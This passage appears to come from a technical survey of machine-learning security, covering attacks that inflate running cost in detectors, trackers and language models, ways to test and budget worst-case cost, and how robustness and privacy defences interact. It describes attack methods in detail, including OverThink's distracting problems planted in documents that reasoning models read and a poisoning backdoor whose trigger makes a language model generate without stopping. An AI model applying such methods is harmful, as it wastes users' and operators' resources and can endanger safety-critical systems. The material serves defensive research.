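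In the researchers' video test, which used the strongest setting, NMS time rose from 3 to 40.5 milliseconds per frame and the whole detector's time rose from 24.7 to 62.2, so the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second. NMS took 13.5 times as long, but the whole detector took only 2.5 times as long because NMS normally accounts for just 12% of its time. The paper reports this as a 251% increase, although 2.5 times as long is an increase of about 150%.

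The attack in *Overload* drops the terms for box size and overlap and concentrates on confidence. In a test with artificial boxes, adding candidates made NMS up to 20 times slower, while varying how many survived the filter changed the time only about twofold. The attack also divides the image into a grid and focuses more on cells where it can still add objects.

The attack's effect on the smaller of its main YOLO test models varied, and was large only when the image produced many candidates. The effect on the larger model, YOLOv5s, was more consistent, with most attacked images producing over 20,000 false candidates out of a possible 25,200. On the Jetson NX, the small computer mentioned earlier, YOLOv5s's median time rose from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. On three larger graphics processors, the average slowdown was 3.4 to 5.6 times. Detection accuracy fell almost to zero, so anyone checking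 the detections would notice the attack.

An attacker also needs to know a lot about the detector. A Phantom Sponges perturbation made for YOLOv5 did not slow YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, but a perturbation trained on all three versions slowed all three. A later re-evaluation, EVADE, also found that such attacks do not transfer between YOLO versions.

### Tracks that build up over time

A self-driving car also has to follow objects from one frame to the next. A typical tracker compares every tracked object with every new detection. It makes 400 comparisons for 20 tracked objects and 20 detections, and 850,000 for 1,700 tracked objects and 500 detections. Trackers usually keep a lost object for several frames in case it reappears, so false objects can pile up.

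*SlowTrack* (2023) describes an attack on the detector and tracker together, and reports that it slowed tracking by an average factor of 453.8 and the whole camera pipeline by an average factor of 28.4. If only tracking slowed down, then tracking normally took about 6% of the total time. This estimate is rough because both factors are averages and the attack may slow other stages too.

In a driving simulator, 95% of attacked vehicles crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks. The attack requires white-box access, and its developers say they do not know whether it would work in the physical world.

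In a later measurement on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful small computer, the tracking stage slowed by a smaller factor, about 43. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. A standard tracking-accuracy score fell from 57.19 to 1.08. If accuracy fell as sharply in the simulator, wrong tracks as well as late ones may have contributed to the crashes.

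*SlowPerception* (2024) reports a physical version that uses a projector to cast patterns into the driving scene. The delay averaged 2.5 seconds and the number of tracks averaged 1,918. The delays were shorter than in the digital tests, but 2.5 seconds is long enough for a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour to cover about 35 metres.

Replacing the detector with one that doesn't use NMS leaves the tracker vulnerable. Gu and colleagues describe TrackFlood, an attack on systems with such detectors. The detector's running time hardly changed, but false detections overloaded the tracker. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, one tracking system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long overall and missed no deadlines. At 32/255, a much more visible perturbation, the slowdown reached 13.54 times with another tracker.

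### Long outputs and long reasoning

A language model generates text one token at a time, running the network again for each token. It stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a limit set by the operator. An attacker can therefore increase the computation by delaying the end marker.

If a typical answer has 50 tokens and the operator limits answers to 2,000, an attack that reaches the limit makes the model take 40 times as many steps. With a limit of 500, the same attack makes it take only 10 times as many, so a reported increase may reflect the operator's settings as much as the attack's strength. Running time can also grow by a different factor than the number of steps, because the time per step depends on memory use and on how the server combines requests.

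The table gives figures from the survey by Gu and colleagues:

| Attack | Target | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|
| NMTSloth | Translation models | 1.9 to 32.5 times the processing time |
| SlothSpeech | Speech recognition | Up to 40 times the processing time |
| Engorgio | Open language models | About 2 to 13 times the output length |
| Verbose Images | Models that describe images | 7.9 and 8.6 times the output length on two datasets |
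| ReasoningBomb | Reasoning models | 6 to 7 times the tokens |
| OverThink | Reasoning models that read outside documents | Up to 46 times the reasoning tokens |

NMTSloth slowed translation models by changing a single character or token in the input. Its developers found that 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had an output limit between 500 and 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs, so the attack could make outputs much longer before reaching the limit.

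Attackers can make reasoning models produce even longer outputs, because these models write out intermediate steps before answering. ReasoningBomb produced an average of 18,759 tokens per response. The output was 286.7 times as long as the attacker's prompt, and six to seven times as long as the output for ordinary queries.

OverThink places distracting problems in public material that a model may read while answering someone else's question. The model spends extra tokens on them but still answers the user correctly, so checking the answer would not reveal the attack. The user or the operator pays for the extra tokens, even though the attacker never sends the model a request.

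An attack on a shared server can also slow it down for other users. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called Fill and Squeeze, which fills the memory that a server uses for unfinished responses and forces it to interrupt other requests. The attack made the first token of a response take 20 to 280 times as long to arrive, and they found that long outputs alone had less effect.

### Models altered to cost more

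The attacks described so far work only while the attacker can influence the system's inputs. An attacker who changes the model itself can make ordinary inputs take more computation too, so an input filter has nothing unusual to detect.

Sponge poisoning changes how a network trains. For a small share of the training examples, the attacker replaces the usual loss with

L(x, y; θ) − λE(x; θ), where E is the sum, over all activations a, of a²/(a² + σ)

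Each term in E is close to 0 when an activation is zero and close to 1 when it clearly isn't. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.99. Training rewards the network for correct answers and for having few zero activations, and λ sets the balance. A plain count of non-zero activations would give no useful gradient, so the attack uses this smooth version.

In sponge poisoning, the attacker has to control some of the training updates, for example because the victim has outsourced the training. Poisoned data alone is not enough, despite the name. According to Gu and colleagues, control of 5% to 15% of the updates raised simulated energy use by up to 1.57 times, while accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) applies the same training rule to models that run on users' own devices.

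*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) also tests whether a victim can repair the damage by training the network to produce more zeros. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this reduced energy use from 92.2% to 77.0% of what the network would use without zero-skipping, and accuracy barely changed. But the repair took as much training as a new model.

SkipSponge, an attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, raises biases in an already trained network so that more values are positive when they reach a ReLU. It starts where these values are most negative on average, raises each bias in small steps, and undoes a step if accuracy falls too far or energy use drops. If the values entering a ReLU are normally distributed with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% of them are positive. Raising the bias by 0.5 increases that share to about 31%.

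The attack needs less than 1% of the training data. Across image classifiers, image generators and autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct data), it raised simulated energy use by 1.4% to 13.1%. This selection compares it with sponge poisoning on image classifiers:

| Network and data | Original accuracy | SkipSponge: accuracy | SkipSponge: extra energy | Sponge poisoning: accuracy | Sponge poisoning: extra energy |
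|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, MNIST | 99% | 94% | 11.8% | 97% | 8.9% |
| VGG-16, TinyImageNet | 55% | 50% | 3.3% | 44% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92% | 87% | 3.0% | 91% | 22.6% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 57% | 52% | 1.4% | 54% | 24.8% |

Te Lintelo and colleagues emphasise that SkipSponge is hard to detect, because it changes the network's internal values less than sponge poisoning does. But on these classifiers it lowered accuracy by five points, which an operator might notice sooner than a 1.4% rise in energy use. It worked better on the image generators and autoencoders, where it raised energy use more than sponge poisoning did in every test.

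Altered weights can also affect the other bottlenecks. Gu and colleagues report an attack that used Rowhammer, the memory fault described in the previous section, to flip 31 bits in a detector's parameters. The changes overloaded NMS and raised latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds, which they report as a factor of 20.4. BitHydra, an attack on language models, suppressed the end marker by flipping only one to four bits, so responses ran until they reached an external limit.

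Poisoned training data can suppress the end marker too. In one attack, poisoning less than 1% of the data made a language model generate text without stopping whenever the input contained a trigger, and the effect survived later safety training. A similar backdoor in an object detector prolongs NMS only on images that contain the trigger. A developer who measured running time on inputs without the trigger would not detect either backdoor.

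## Testing a network's worst-case running cost

Like the accuracy tests described earlier, a search for the inputs with the highest running cost may miss the worst case. The result can also depend heavily on what the tester counts as running cost and which ordinary inputs the tester uses for comparison.

### Choosing ordinary inputs for comparison

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

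amplification factor = cost of the attacked input / median cost of matched ordinary inputs

The ordinary inputs should involve the same kind of task as the attack inputs and run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and load from other requests. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the tester divides the altered input's resource use by the original's.

Comparing a crafted input only with inputs that match it on the quantity the attack increases hides the attack. Suppose a crafted ten-word sentence makes a translation model write 480 tokens, while the median for ordinary ten-word sentences is 12. The crafted sentence increases output length by a factor of 40. A tester who compares it with other inputs that also produce 480 tokens gets a factor of 1, and one who compares it with a single sentence that has a 4-token translation gets 120.

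Published figures can depend just as heavily on the baseline. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested adaptive networks, which save computation by skipping layers or exiting early. One of them used 38.68 million arithmetic operations on the ordinary image that needed the fewest, 110.47 million on average and 252.22 million on the image that needed the most. The study's largest reported increase, 552%, almost exactly matches the increase from the lowest of these figures to the highest. An attacked image that needs 252 million operations therefore uses 6.5 times as many as the lowest figure, 2.3 times as many as the average and the same number as the highest. Some ordinary photographs already needed that much computation, but an attacker could make every image need it.

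The absolute increase can also be large when the factor is small. In the spiking-network tests described earlier, the network with the smallest factor under a universal attack (1.09) had the largest absolute increase, an estimated 808 microjoules per input, because its ordinary energy use was the highest. If the ordinary median is zero, as when a detector finds no candidate boxes, the factor is undefined and the tester should report the absolute change.

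### Operations, energy, delay, deadlines and useful throughput

Operation counts are easy to reproduce because they don't depend on the hardware. Energy use affects battery life, and users notice delay, but both vary with the device, so testers have to repeat the measurements.

The DeepPerform study checked how well operation counts predict the other two on a small Jetson TX2 computer. The correlation with delay ranged from 0.48 to 0.99 across five networks. Even a high correlation doesn't mean that delay grows in proportion to operations. For one network, the correlation was 0.97 on the graphics processor, yet test inputs that raised operations by 228% raised delay by only 72% to 76%. On the ordinary processor, delay rose by 210% to 257%.

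A system with a deadline needs another measure, the share of results that arrive late. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in percentage points, because a well-built system rarely misses deadlines and a ratio would exaggerate small changes. If the share of late results rises from 0.1% to 2%, the ratio is 20, but the increase is only 1.9 percentage points. If it rises from 10% to 100%, the ratio is only 10, even though the system has failed because every result is late.

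For a shared server, the tester should measure how many useful requests the server completes per second and how long other users wait. GateDrain, an attack on devices that send uncertain inputs to a shared cloud server, increased demand by a factor of only 2.16. But when the server was already near capacity, the 99th-percentile delay for ordinary requests grew by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8.

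### EREBA and DeepPerform

A tester with black-box access can't compute which changes to an input will raise its cost. Attacking a substitute network doesn't solve the problem, because expensive inputs transfer poorly between adaptive networks. Haque, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2022), in *EREBA*, found that only 4 of 12 pairs of networks passed a 50% threshold on two measures of transfer. Their tool learns to predict the energy use directly:

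1. Run 50,000 training images through the target model, 20 times each, and record the energy. Discard readings more than 50% above the image's median and average the rest.
2. Train a second network, the estimator, to predict this energy from the image.
3. Use the estimator's gradient to find a change δ that minimises ‖δ‖ − c · (predicted energy for x + δ), where c sets how much the change may show.
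4. Run the altered image on the target model and measure the real energy.

A second mode drops the limit on δ and builds a noise image that maximizes predicted energy use. The table gives the average increase in energy use on CIFAR-10. The third column shows the worst of 14 common image effects, either blur or snow, and the fourth shows attacks on a substitute model.

| Network | EREBA, small changes | Common image effect | Substitute | EREBA, noise |
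|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop | 68% | 16% | 136% | 98% |
| BranchyNet | 289% | 154% | 118% | 529% |
| RANet | 885% | 1,481% | 555% | 1,846% |

The paper's headline increase of 2,000% thus applies only to noise images on one network. On the same network, blur increased energy use more than EREBA's small changes did, so a tester should try common image effects before a learned attack. The substitute model did best on BlockDrop, whose design it shared. EREBA doesn't require the network's weights, but it needs about a million energy readings from the device, so it suits a manufacturer better than a remote attacker.

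DeepPerform uses white-box access to produce test inputs quickly. It trains a generator that takes an ordinary image and outputs a small change to it. A discriminator pushes the result to look like an ordinary image, and a penalty keeps the change small. Another part of the loss compares the target network's operation count,

cost = the sum, over the blocks that run, of the operations in each block

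with the count when every block runs, so the generator learns to switch on as many blocks as it can.

Once trained, the generator takes 6 to 10 milliseconds to produce each test input. ILFO, an older method that optimises each image separately, takes 28 to 177 seconds per input. But training the generator also takes time, so ILFO is quicker if the tester needs fewer than about 200 inputs.

DeepPerform raised the number of operations by 31% to 228% on average, more than ILFO on four of the five networks. For three networks, the paper reports identical operation counts for L2 and L∞ changes although the measured delays differ. This suggests a copying error, so the exact figures may be wrong.

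Random noise can increase a network's energy use even without an attack. On a Samsung phone, a battery charge that lasted for 10,000 ordinary images lasted for only 3,576 to 6,332 images with random noise added. A test should therefore also report the effect of random changes, to show how much the search for worst-case inputs adds.

### NMTSloth and WAFFLE

Text needs a different search because words can't change by small amounts. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *NMTSloth*, tested translation models by delaying the marker that ends the output. The tool repeats three steps:

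1. Compute which input tokens most affect the probability of the end marker, using the gradient.
2. Change the most important token by adding a character, swapping in another token, or substituting a word that keeps the sentence's structure.
3. Run every candidate and keep the one with the longest output.

Adding the letter "b" to one German word increased a public model's response time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. The table shows the average increase in delay on an ordinary processor after one change:

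| Translation model | Output limit, tokens | Added character | Swapped token | Same-structure word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 765% | 3,154% | 147% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 27% | 49% | 86% |
| Google T5 | 200 | 191% | 352% | 86% |

The range of 85% to 3,153% in the paper's summary leaves out the two weakest results. The model with the highest output limit also slowed down the most, so the limit probably explains part of the difference. Four tools that look for wrong translations raised the delay by no more than about 20%, which shows that tests for accuracy can miss inputs that cause long delays.

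*LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to nine language models and added a mode that finds important tokens without gradients. One extra character increased a code-writing model's response time from 0.6 to 9.1 seconds. The paper gives several ranges for its overall results, and the largest increase in delay varies between them from 3,154% to 12,536%, so its individual examples are more useful than its overall figures.

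*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) presents WAFFLE, a test for language models with early exits. WAFFLE scores a text by how close each exit's probabilities are to an even split. With two classes, probabilities of 90% and 10% score 0.2, and probabilities of 60% and 40% score 0.8. WAFFLE removes each word in turn to see which removals raise the score most. Starting with those words, it tries synonyms that are the same part of speech and keep the sentence's meaning similar, until the score is high enough or it runs out of words.

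The researchers measured the results by efficacy, the measure from the previous section that is near 1 when most inputs exit early. They tested DeeBERT, an early-exit version of the language model BERT. On the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, WAFFLE cut DeeBERT's efficacy from 0.35 to 0.10, while an ordinary attack on accuracy cut it only to 0.33. On another task, the ordinary attack raised efficacy from 0.36 to 0.40, so the model ran faster while making more mistakes.

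WAFFLE also lowered accuracy, from 88% to 62% in the first case. Some of that drop may not reflect real errors, though the delay is real regardless. Many successful changes made the subject and verb disagree, and one example replaces "He" with "Her" in a task that asks whether a sentence is grammatical, which probably changes the right answer.

### EVADE's test of attacks on object detectors

The generators measure running cost in a setting the researchers chose. EVADE, a framework by Monteuuis and colleagues, tests whether attacks still work when the setting changes. According to Gu and colleagues, it covers the four attacks with public code that target non-maximum suppression (NMS), the removal of duplicate boxes: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. The evaluation used 7 hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, 3 datasets, 3 export formats and 3 defences, and generated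 114 sets of attacked images.

The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions or between sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which detector is in use. The universal perturbations of Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges also failed on a new dataset, even when both datasets showed road scenes. But all four attacks still worked when the model was exported to a different format, and Overload also worked on models with weights compressed to 8 bits.

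EVADE also found that NMS attacks could not exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds when NMS ran on a graphics processor. The researchers timed NMS with artificial boxes, rather than timing each attack on each platform, and checked whether a detector could pass on enough boxes to exceed the limit. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. Because of this difference, attacks on an ordinary processor could reach 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second with YOLOv8.

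This conclusion depends on the time limit. Another attack, Groundswell, raised a detector's total time on a desktop graphics processor from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, far below 100 milliseconds but above the 30-millisecond limit that its developers set for a self-driving car. A version that preserved more of the real detections took 24 milliseconds, within that limit. *Overload* notes that NMS takes negligible time on high-end graphics processors but a critical amount on small devices. The original attack papers omit several settings that strongly affect the result, including how many boxes could enter NMS, so it is hard to tell how far they disagree with EVADE.

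The defences seemed to work well. One lowered the maximum number of objects the software reports from 300 to 10. Under attack, this cut the number of boxes left after NMS from 152–300 to 6–8, compared with 5 for ordinary images. An image purifier brought the count down to 4 or 5. JPEG compression was less consistent, leaving 55 boxes under Overload on one model and 64 under Daedalus on another.

Gu and colleagues object that this metric counts the boxes left after filtering, while the amount of computation depends on how many go in. With the limit at 10, NMS could still compare 20,000 candidates before the software discarded all but ten, so a low count doesn't show that NMS ran faster. The purifier acts before the detector and probably does reduce the computation, but EVADE did not test it or JPEG against attacks adapted to the defence. In the GateDrain tests, adapted attacks defeated all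 twelve preprocessing defences, including JPEG.

### From a slow stage to a late system

Suppose a camera system takes 60 milliseconds to process each frame, and one stage accounts for 3 of them. If an attack slows that stage 20-fold, the stage takes 60 milliseconds and the total becomes 57 + 60 = 117 milliseconds, less than twice the original. The system would still meet a deadline of 150 milliseconds but would miss one of 100.

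The tester can also work backwards from the deadline. If T is the ordinary total, D the deadline and f the stage's share of the total, the system is late only if the stage slows by a factor of more than

1 + (D/T − 1)/f

With f = 0.05 and T = 60, this factor is about 14 for a 100-millisecond deadline and 31 for a 150-millisecond deadline. If the software limits the stage to a 20-fold slowdown, no attack on that stage alone can make a single frame miss the 150-millisecond deadline.

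Frames that arrive in a steady stream may still miss the deadline. If a new frame arrives every 100 milliseconds and the system handles one at a time, each frame waits 17 milliseconds longer than the one before. The first result takes 117 milliseconds, the second 134 and the third 151, which is too late.

An attacker may be able to slow several stages of a system at once. AESOP, an attack on a system of several models, increased operations by a factor of 2,407 when it targeted the path requiring the most computation, compared with 117 when it targeted the most vulnerable single model. Queue limits prevented some of the delay but forced the system to discard 96.7% of its data. The harm depends on what the system does when a result is late or missing. A car, for example, might stop safely or keep driving on old information.

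### Work budgets

A work budget limits how much intermediate work a stage accepts, and which stage it protects depends on where the limit applies. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) may make about 288 million comparisons if it receives 24,000 candidates. If the system passes on only the 1,000 most confident ones, NMS makes at most 499,500. If the system instead limits the output of NMS to the best 300 results, the next stage has less to do, but NMS can still make 288 million comparisons unless it stops as soon as it has enough results. Common implementations finish NMS before applying the output limit.

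A limit on output length also limits how much computation a language model does, because the model takes one step to generate each token. NMTSloth's developers argue that a low limit would cut off legitimate translations. But the longest sentence in the five language pairs they tabulate had a length of 180. Most public models set the limit at 500 to 600. If the developers counted length in the models' own tokens, a limit of 200 would have cut off none of the sentences in those pairs.

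A tracker needs limits on both new detections and stored tracks. If it accepts 500 detections per frame and keeps lost objects for 30 frames, false tracks can build up towards 15,000. TrackShield limits how many tracks and detections enter each matching step, using counts that 99% of ordinary frames stay below. Against the SlowTrack attack, these limits alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds. Removing suspicious tracks as well cut it to 6.3 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%.

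TrackShield did not restore the tracker's accuracy under attack, and its developers did not test an adaptive attack. It also left earlier processing steps unprotected. In a tracker that first compares the appearance of every detected object, that comparison still took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds of tracking time under attack. Limiting the running time of one stage therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the total.

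Budgets can also harm ordinary users. One limit on detections kept a system's delay under attack within 1% of normal, but let through only 42% of the real detections. A limit on total requests from unknown users protected a cloud server from GateDrain, but raised the share of legitimate requests the server refused from 2.8% to 52.1%.

### Proven limits on cost

None of the four test generators proves that the inputs it finds are the worst case. EREBA's noise mode can choose any image and is meant to find the one that uses the most energy. On a RANet trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 photographs, it raised energy use by 480%, well short of the 1,113% reached by making small changes to photographs. The network confidently labelled the noise "road" or "shrew" and exited early.

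Some maximums follow directly from a system's design. An adaptive network does the most work when it runs every block, so a tester can find its maximum by switching off the skipping and counting the operations. An output limit of 512 allows at most 512 generation steps. TrackShield's limits cap the number of comparisons in each matching step, even if it fails to detect suspicious tracks.

These proofs limit the amount of work, not the time it takes. In real-time systems engineering, worst-case execution time means a time limit that holds for every permitted input and every state of the software and hardware. Gu and colleagues explain that such a limit is especially hard to establish on graphics processors, where memory caches, competing programs and changing clock speeds all affect the time. A limit based only on ordinary inputs is unsafe if an attacker can choose the input.

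One partial alternative is a version of NMS that takes the same time whatever the image contains, which Biton and colleagues explored mainly to stop its timing from leaking information. Memory access and later stages can still make the total time vary. Another is a timer that stops a task if it runs too long, but the system then loses some or all of the result.

Formal verification could in principle prove a lower maximum number of operations for inputs near a particular image. If a verifier proved that the third exit's confidence stays above the threshold everywhere within the perturbation budget, no attack within that budget could make the network run past the third exit. The proof would not limit running time, and it would apply only around the images the tester had checked.

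## How attacks and defences of one kind affect the others

A network that passes the tests for one kind of attack is not necessarily safer against the other two, and some defences make a different attack easier. The evidence comes from experiments that measured two properties of the same networks, in most cases robustness to adversarial examples and leakage of training data.

### Adversarial training and membership inference

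*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) tests whether adversarial training makes it easier to tell which images were in the training set. The simplest attack guesses that an image was in the set if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. A version for robust networks first perturbs the image with PGD, then applies the threshold to the network's confidence on the perturbed image.

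Half of the test records came from the training set, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. The table shows how often the better of the two attacks was right:

| Data | Training budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 8/255 | 55.85% | 68.83% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 57.12% | 64.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.43% | 75.67% |
| Phone motion sensors | 0.05 | 55.36% | 60.13% |

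The researchers chose the threshold that worked best in each case, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

Adversarial training lowers the loss across a neighbourhood of each training image, so each image has more influence on the network. The resulting robustness carries over poorly to new images. Under PGD, the robust CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96% of training images but only 47% of test images, so correct classification under PGD is a sign that an image was in the training set. When the perturbation budget used in training rose from 2/255 to 4/255, the accuracy of an attack that infers whether an image was in the training set rose from 66.54% to 72.43%.

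Compared with ordinary training, one certified training method raised the attack's accuracy to 76.05% on Yale faces, but three methods lowered it to between 50% and 53% on Fashion-MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST networks fitted even their training images poorly, so their outputs for training and test images were similar. Certified training on only a fifth of the CIFAR-10 images, a set small enough for the network to fit well, raised the attack's accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

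This suggests that the leak comes from the gap between training and test performance rather than from robustness itself. Song and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding a loss term that pulls the network's scores for ordinary and attacked images closer together. On Yale faces, robust accuracy rose from 77.63% to 88.52%, while the attack's accuracy fell from 68.83% to 63.14%, which is still higher than with ordinary training. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental.

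Another remedy, temperature scaling, lowers a network's confidence by dividing its scores by a constant. It made membership inference less accurate, but in the *Confidently Wrong* experiment described earlier, it made inversion far more successful on a network that a defence had made overconfident.

### Adversarial training and reconstruction

Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, inverted three CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of them adversarially trained. Their basic attack started from a plain grey image and changed the pixels to raise the score for a chosen class. It produced sharp lines and repeating patterns from the ordinary networks, but recognisable animals and vehicles from the adversarially trained one.

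The search quickly found patterns for the ordinary networks, but these were adversarial examples. For the target class "bird", it took 3 steps on an ordinary network and 1,136 on a robust network of the same design. The ordinary network gave its own pattern a bird score of 150 and the robust network's picture a score of 21, which was still above the average of 11 for training images. The ordinary network could therefore recognise the better picture, but the search favoured patterns with higher scores.

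The study has several weaknesses. The robust network trained for twice as many epochs, or passes through the data, and the evidence is mostly visual. An image of a typical bird also contains no private information.

Smith and colleagues ran a more relevant test on face recognisers in 2026, but the result depends on which model evaluates the reconstructions. They scored the same FaceScrub reconstructions with the usual evaluation model and with an adversarially trained one. They also used FaceNet, a separate face recogniser, to measure the distance between each reconstruction and the real photographs, where a smaller distance means a closer likeness.

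| Target network | Usual evaluation model | Adversarially trained evaluation model | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained, smaller budget | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, larger budget | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

Adversarial training reduces the measured leakage under the usual evaluation model but roughly doubles it under the other. Each evaluation model may give higher leakage scores to target networks trained in the same way as itself, because such networks rely on similar features and tend to accept the same false positives. When FaceNet is used to measure leakage, one adversarially trained network leaks slightly more than the ordinary network and the other slightly less. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluation model as the truth. Adversarial training probably makes typical features of a class easier to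 see, but these figures do not establish that it exposes more of a person's face. Human judges could help to settle whether it does.

### What privacy defences do to robustness

The conflict also appears in the other direction. Torp and colleagues ran AutoAttack on networks with defences against inversion. At the usual budget of 8/255, every network scored zero, including the undefended one, so they used much smaller budgets. These are the results for a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub:

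| Defence | Inversion success | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0005 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 89.9% | 12.2% |
| BiDO | 78.0% | 84.7% | 12.1% |
| MID | 39.1% | 77.0% | 0.6% |
| TL-DMI | 19.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across 18 networks, a formula based on ordinary and robust accuracy accounted for about 95% of the variation in inversion success. Because the formula has five fitted coefficients and there were so few networks, the close fit is weaker evidence than the 95% figure suggests. There were also exceptions. On CelebA, networks with MID leaked less than undefended ones and were more robust at the larger of these two budgets.

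The practical harm is also uncertain. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, a budget of 0.0005 is about an eighth of one brightness level, and 0.0025 is less than two thirds of a level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it could not hold such small changes directly. An attacker who can change pixels by 8 levels already defeats the undefended network.

Smith and colleagues checked whether the formula also predicts leakage from other defences and from adversarially trained networks. Its fit, on a scale where 1 is perfect, improved from 0.598 to 0.740 when they used stronger attacks and the adversarially trained evaluation model. A typical prediction was still wrong by about 16 percentage points. Some of the improvement comes from using this evaluation model, because it gives robust networks higher leakage scores.

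Studies disagree about how differentially private training affects robustness. Torp and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger, which found that it can make networks vulnerable, and a 2023 study by Zhang and Bu, which found that private networks can be robust. The 2021 study links the problem to gradient masking, so a weak attack could make a private network look safer than it is. A fair comparison has to report accuracy on unaltered inputs, which private training tends to lower.

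The privacy guarantee limits the influence of training records on a network, so it does not by itself determine how the trained network responds to small changes in its input. An untrained network with random weights, for example, is perfectly private because it has used no records, but it can have adversarial examples.

One defence borrows the mathematics of differential privacy to make a network more robust. It adds noise inside the network so that a small change to the pixels has a limited effect on the output. Song and colleagues found that this defence, too, made membership inference more accurate, so it does not protect the training records.

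### Adversarial examples as an aid to inversion

An attacker can also use adversarial examples to improve an inversion attack. *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) builds on the decoder attack described earlier, in which a second network learns to turn the target model's scores back into images. The usual training loss compares pixels, so the decoder can achieve a low loss by matching large areas of colour while missing the small details that identify a person.

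Their attack needs only black-box access:

1. Send public photographs of other people to the target model and record its scores.
2. Train a copy of the target model on these answers.
3. Alter each photograph slightly until the target model's highest-scoring classes are entirely different, and record the new scores.
4. Train the decoder on the original and altered photographs together. Penalise it for pixel errors and for images that the copy does not classify as expected.

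The altered photograph looks almost the same as the original but has very different scores, so the decoder has to learn which details those scores depend on. On FaceScrub, a separate evaluation model recognised 12.4% of the basic attack's reconstructions. The penalty for wrong classifications raised this to 20.4%, and adding the adversarial examples raised it to 31.7%. In another test, the attack worked almost as well when the researchers made the adversarial examples using the copy, which requires fewer queries to the target.

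At the same time, the average pixel error rose from 0.203 to 0.240. Because the new loss rewards images that a classifier accepts, some of the gain may come from patterns that fool the evaluation model rather than from better likenesses.

Zhou and colleagues suggested adversarial training as a defence because it makes the altered photographs harder to produce. In their tests on handwritten digits, a small training budget could reduce leakage, but a larger one could increase it. When the budget rose from 0.02 to 0.3, the basic attack's success rate rose from 83.9% to 93.2%.

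### Robustness and running cost

Adversarial training does not reliably defend against attacks that increase a network's running time. Coalson and colleagues tried it on early-exit language models against their slowdown attack, WAFFLE, using both ordinary adversarial texts and a version of the training adapted to slowdown. The defended models either lost much of the saving from early exits or kept it but became much less accurate.

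One likely reason is that ordinary adversarial training rewards correct labels, but an early exit can predict the right label with too little confidence to stop the computation. Asking ChatGPT to clean up each text was effective at removing the attack's changes, but running such a large model on every input could easily take more computation than the early exits save.

Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers can also slow a model down. Coalson and colleagues tested TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms, on three early-exit methods. On the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, TextFooler cut PastFuture's efficacy from 0.50 to 0.19 and PABEE's from 0.31 to 0.18, but barely changed DeeBERT's.

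The difference may come from the methods' stopping rules. DeeBERT can stop as soon as one exit has high confidence, even if its answer is wrong. PABEE stops only after several exits in a row give the same prediction, and PastFuture combines predictions from different exits. Changing a word so that the exits give different predictions could therefore delay both PABEE and PastFuture. The paper concludes that ordinary attacks "fail to cause significant slowdown", which fits most of the DeeBERT results but not those for PastFuture.

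### Running time as a leak

Variable running time can reveal information even if nobody tries to slow the system down. In *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023) studied a YOLOv3 object detector that returns labels but hides its confidence scores. The neural network takes about the same time for every image of a given size, but non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes duplicate boxes, takes longer when it receives more boxes.

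Many overlapping boxes pass the confidence filter when the detector identifies a person with high confidence, but only a few pass when its confidence is low. On images of a single object, the rank correlation between the time taken by non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the number of boxes was 0.83.

An attacker can strengthen this signal by tiling copies of the image into a larger one. NMS time is roughly proportional to the number of objects times the number of boxes. If one object produces three boxes instead of two, a single image needs about one extra comparison, while a 7-by-7 grid of copies needs about 49 × 49 = 2,401 extra comparisons. With this grid, the correlation rose to 0.90.

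A remote attacker sees only the total response time. Biton and colleagues therefore sent the detector all-black images of different sizes, which contain no objects, to learn how long the neural network takes. They subtracted that time from the total to estimate NMS time. The estimate remained closely related to the number of boxes when they queried a server through a virtual private network.

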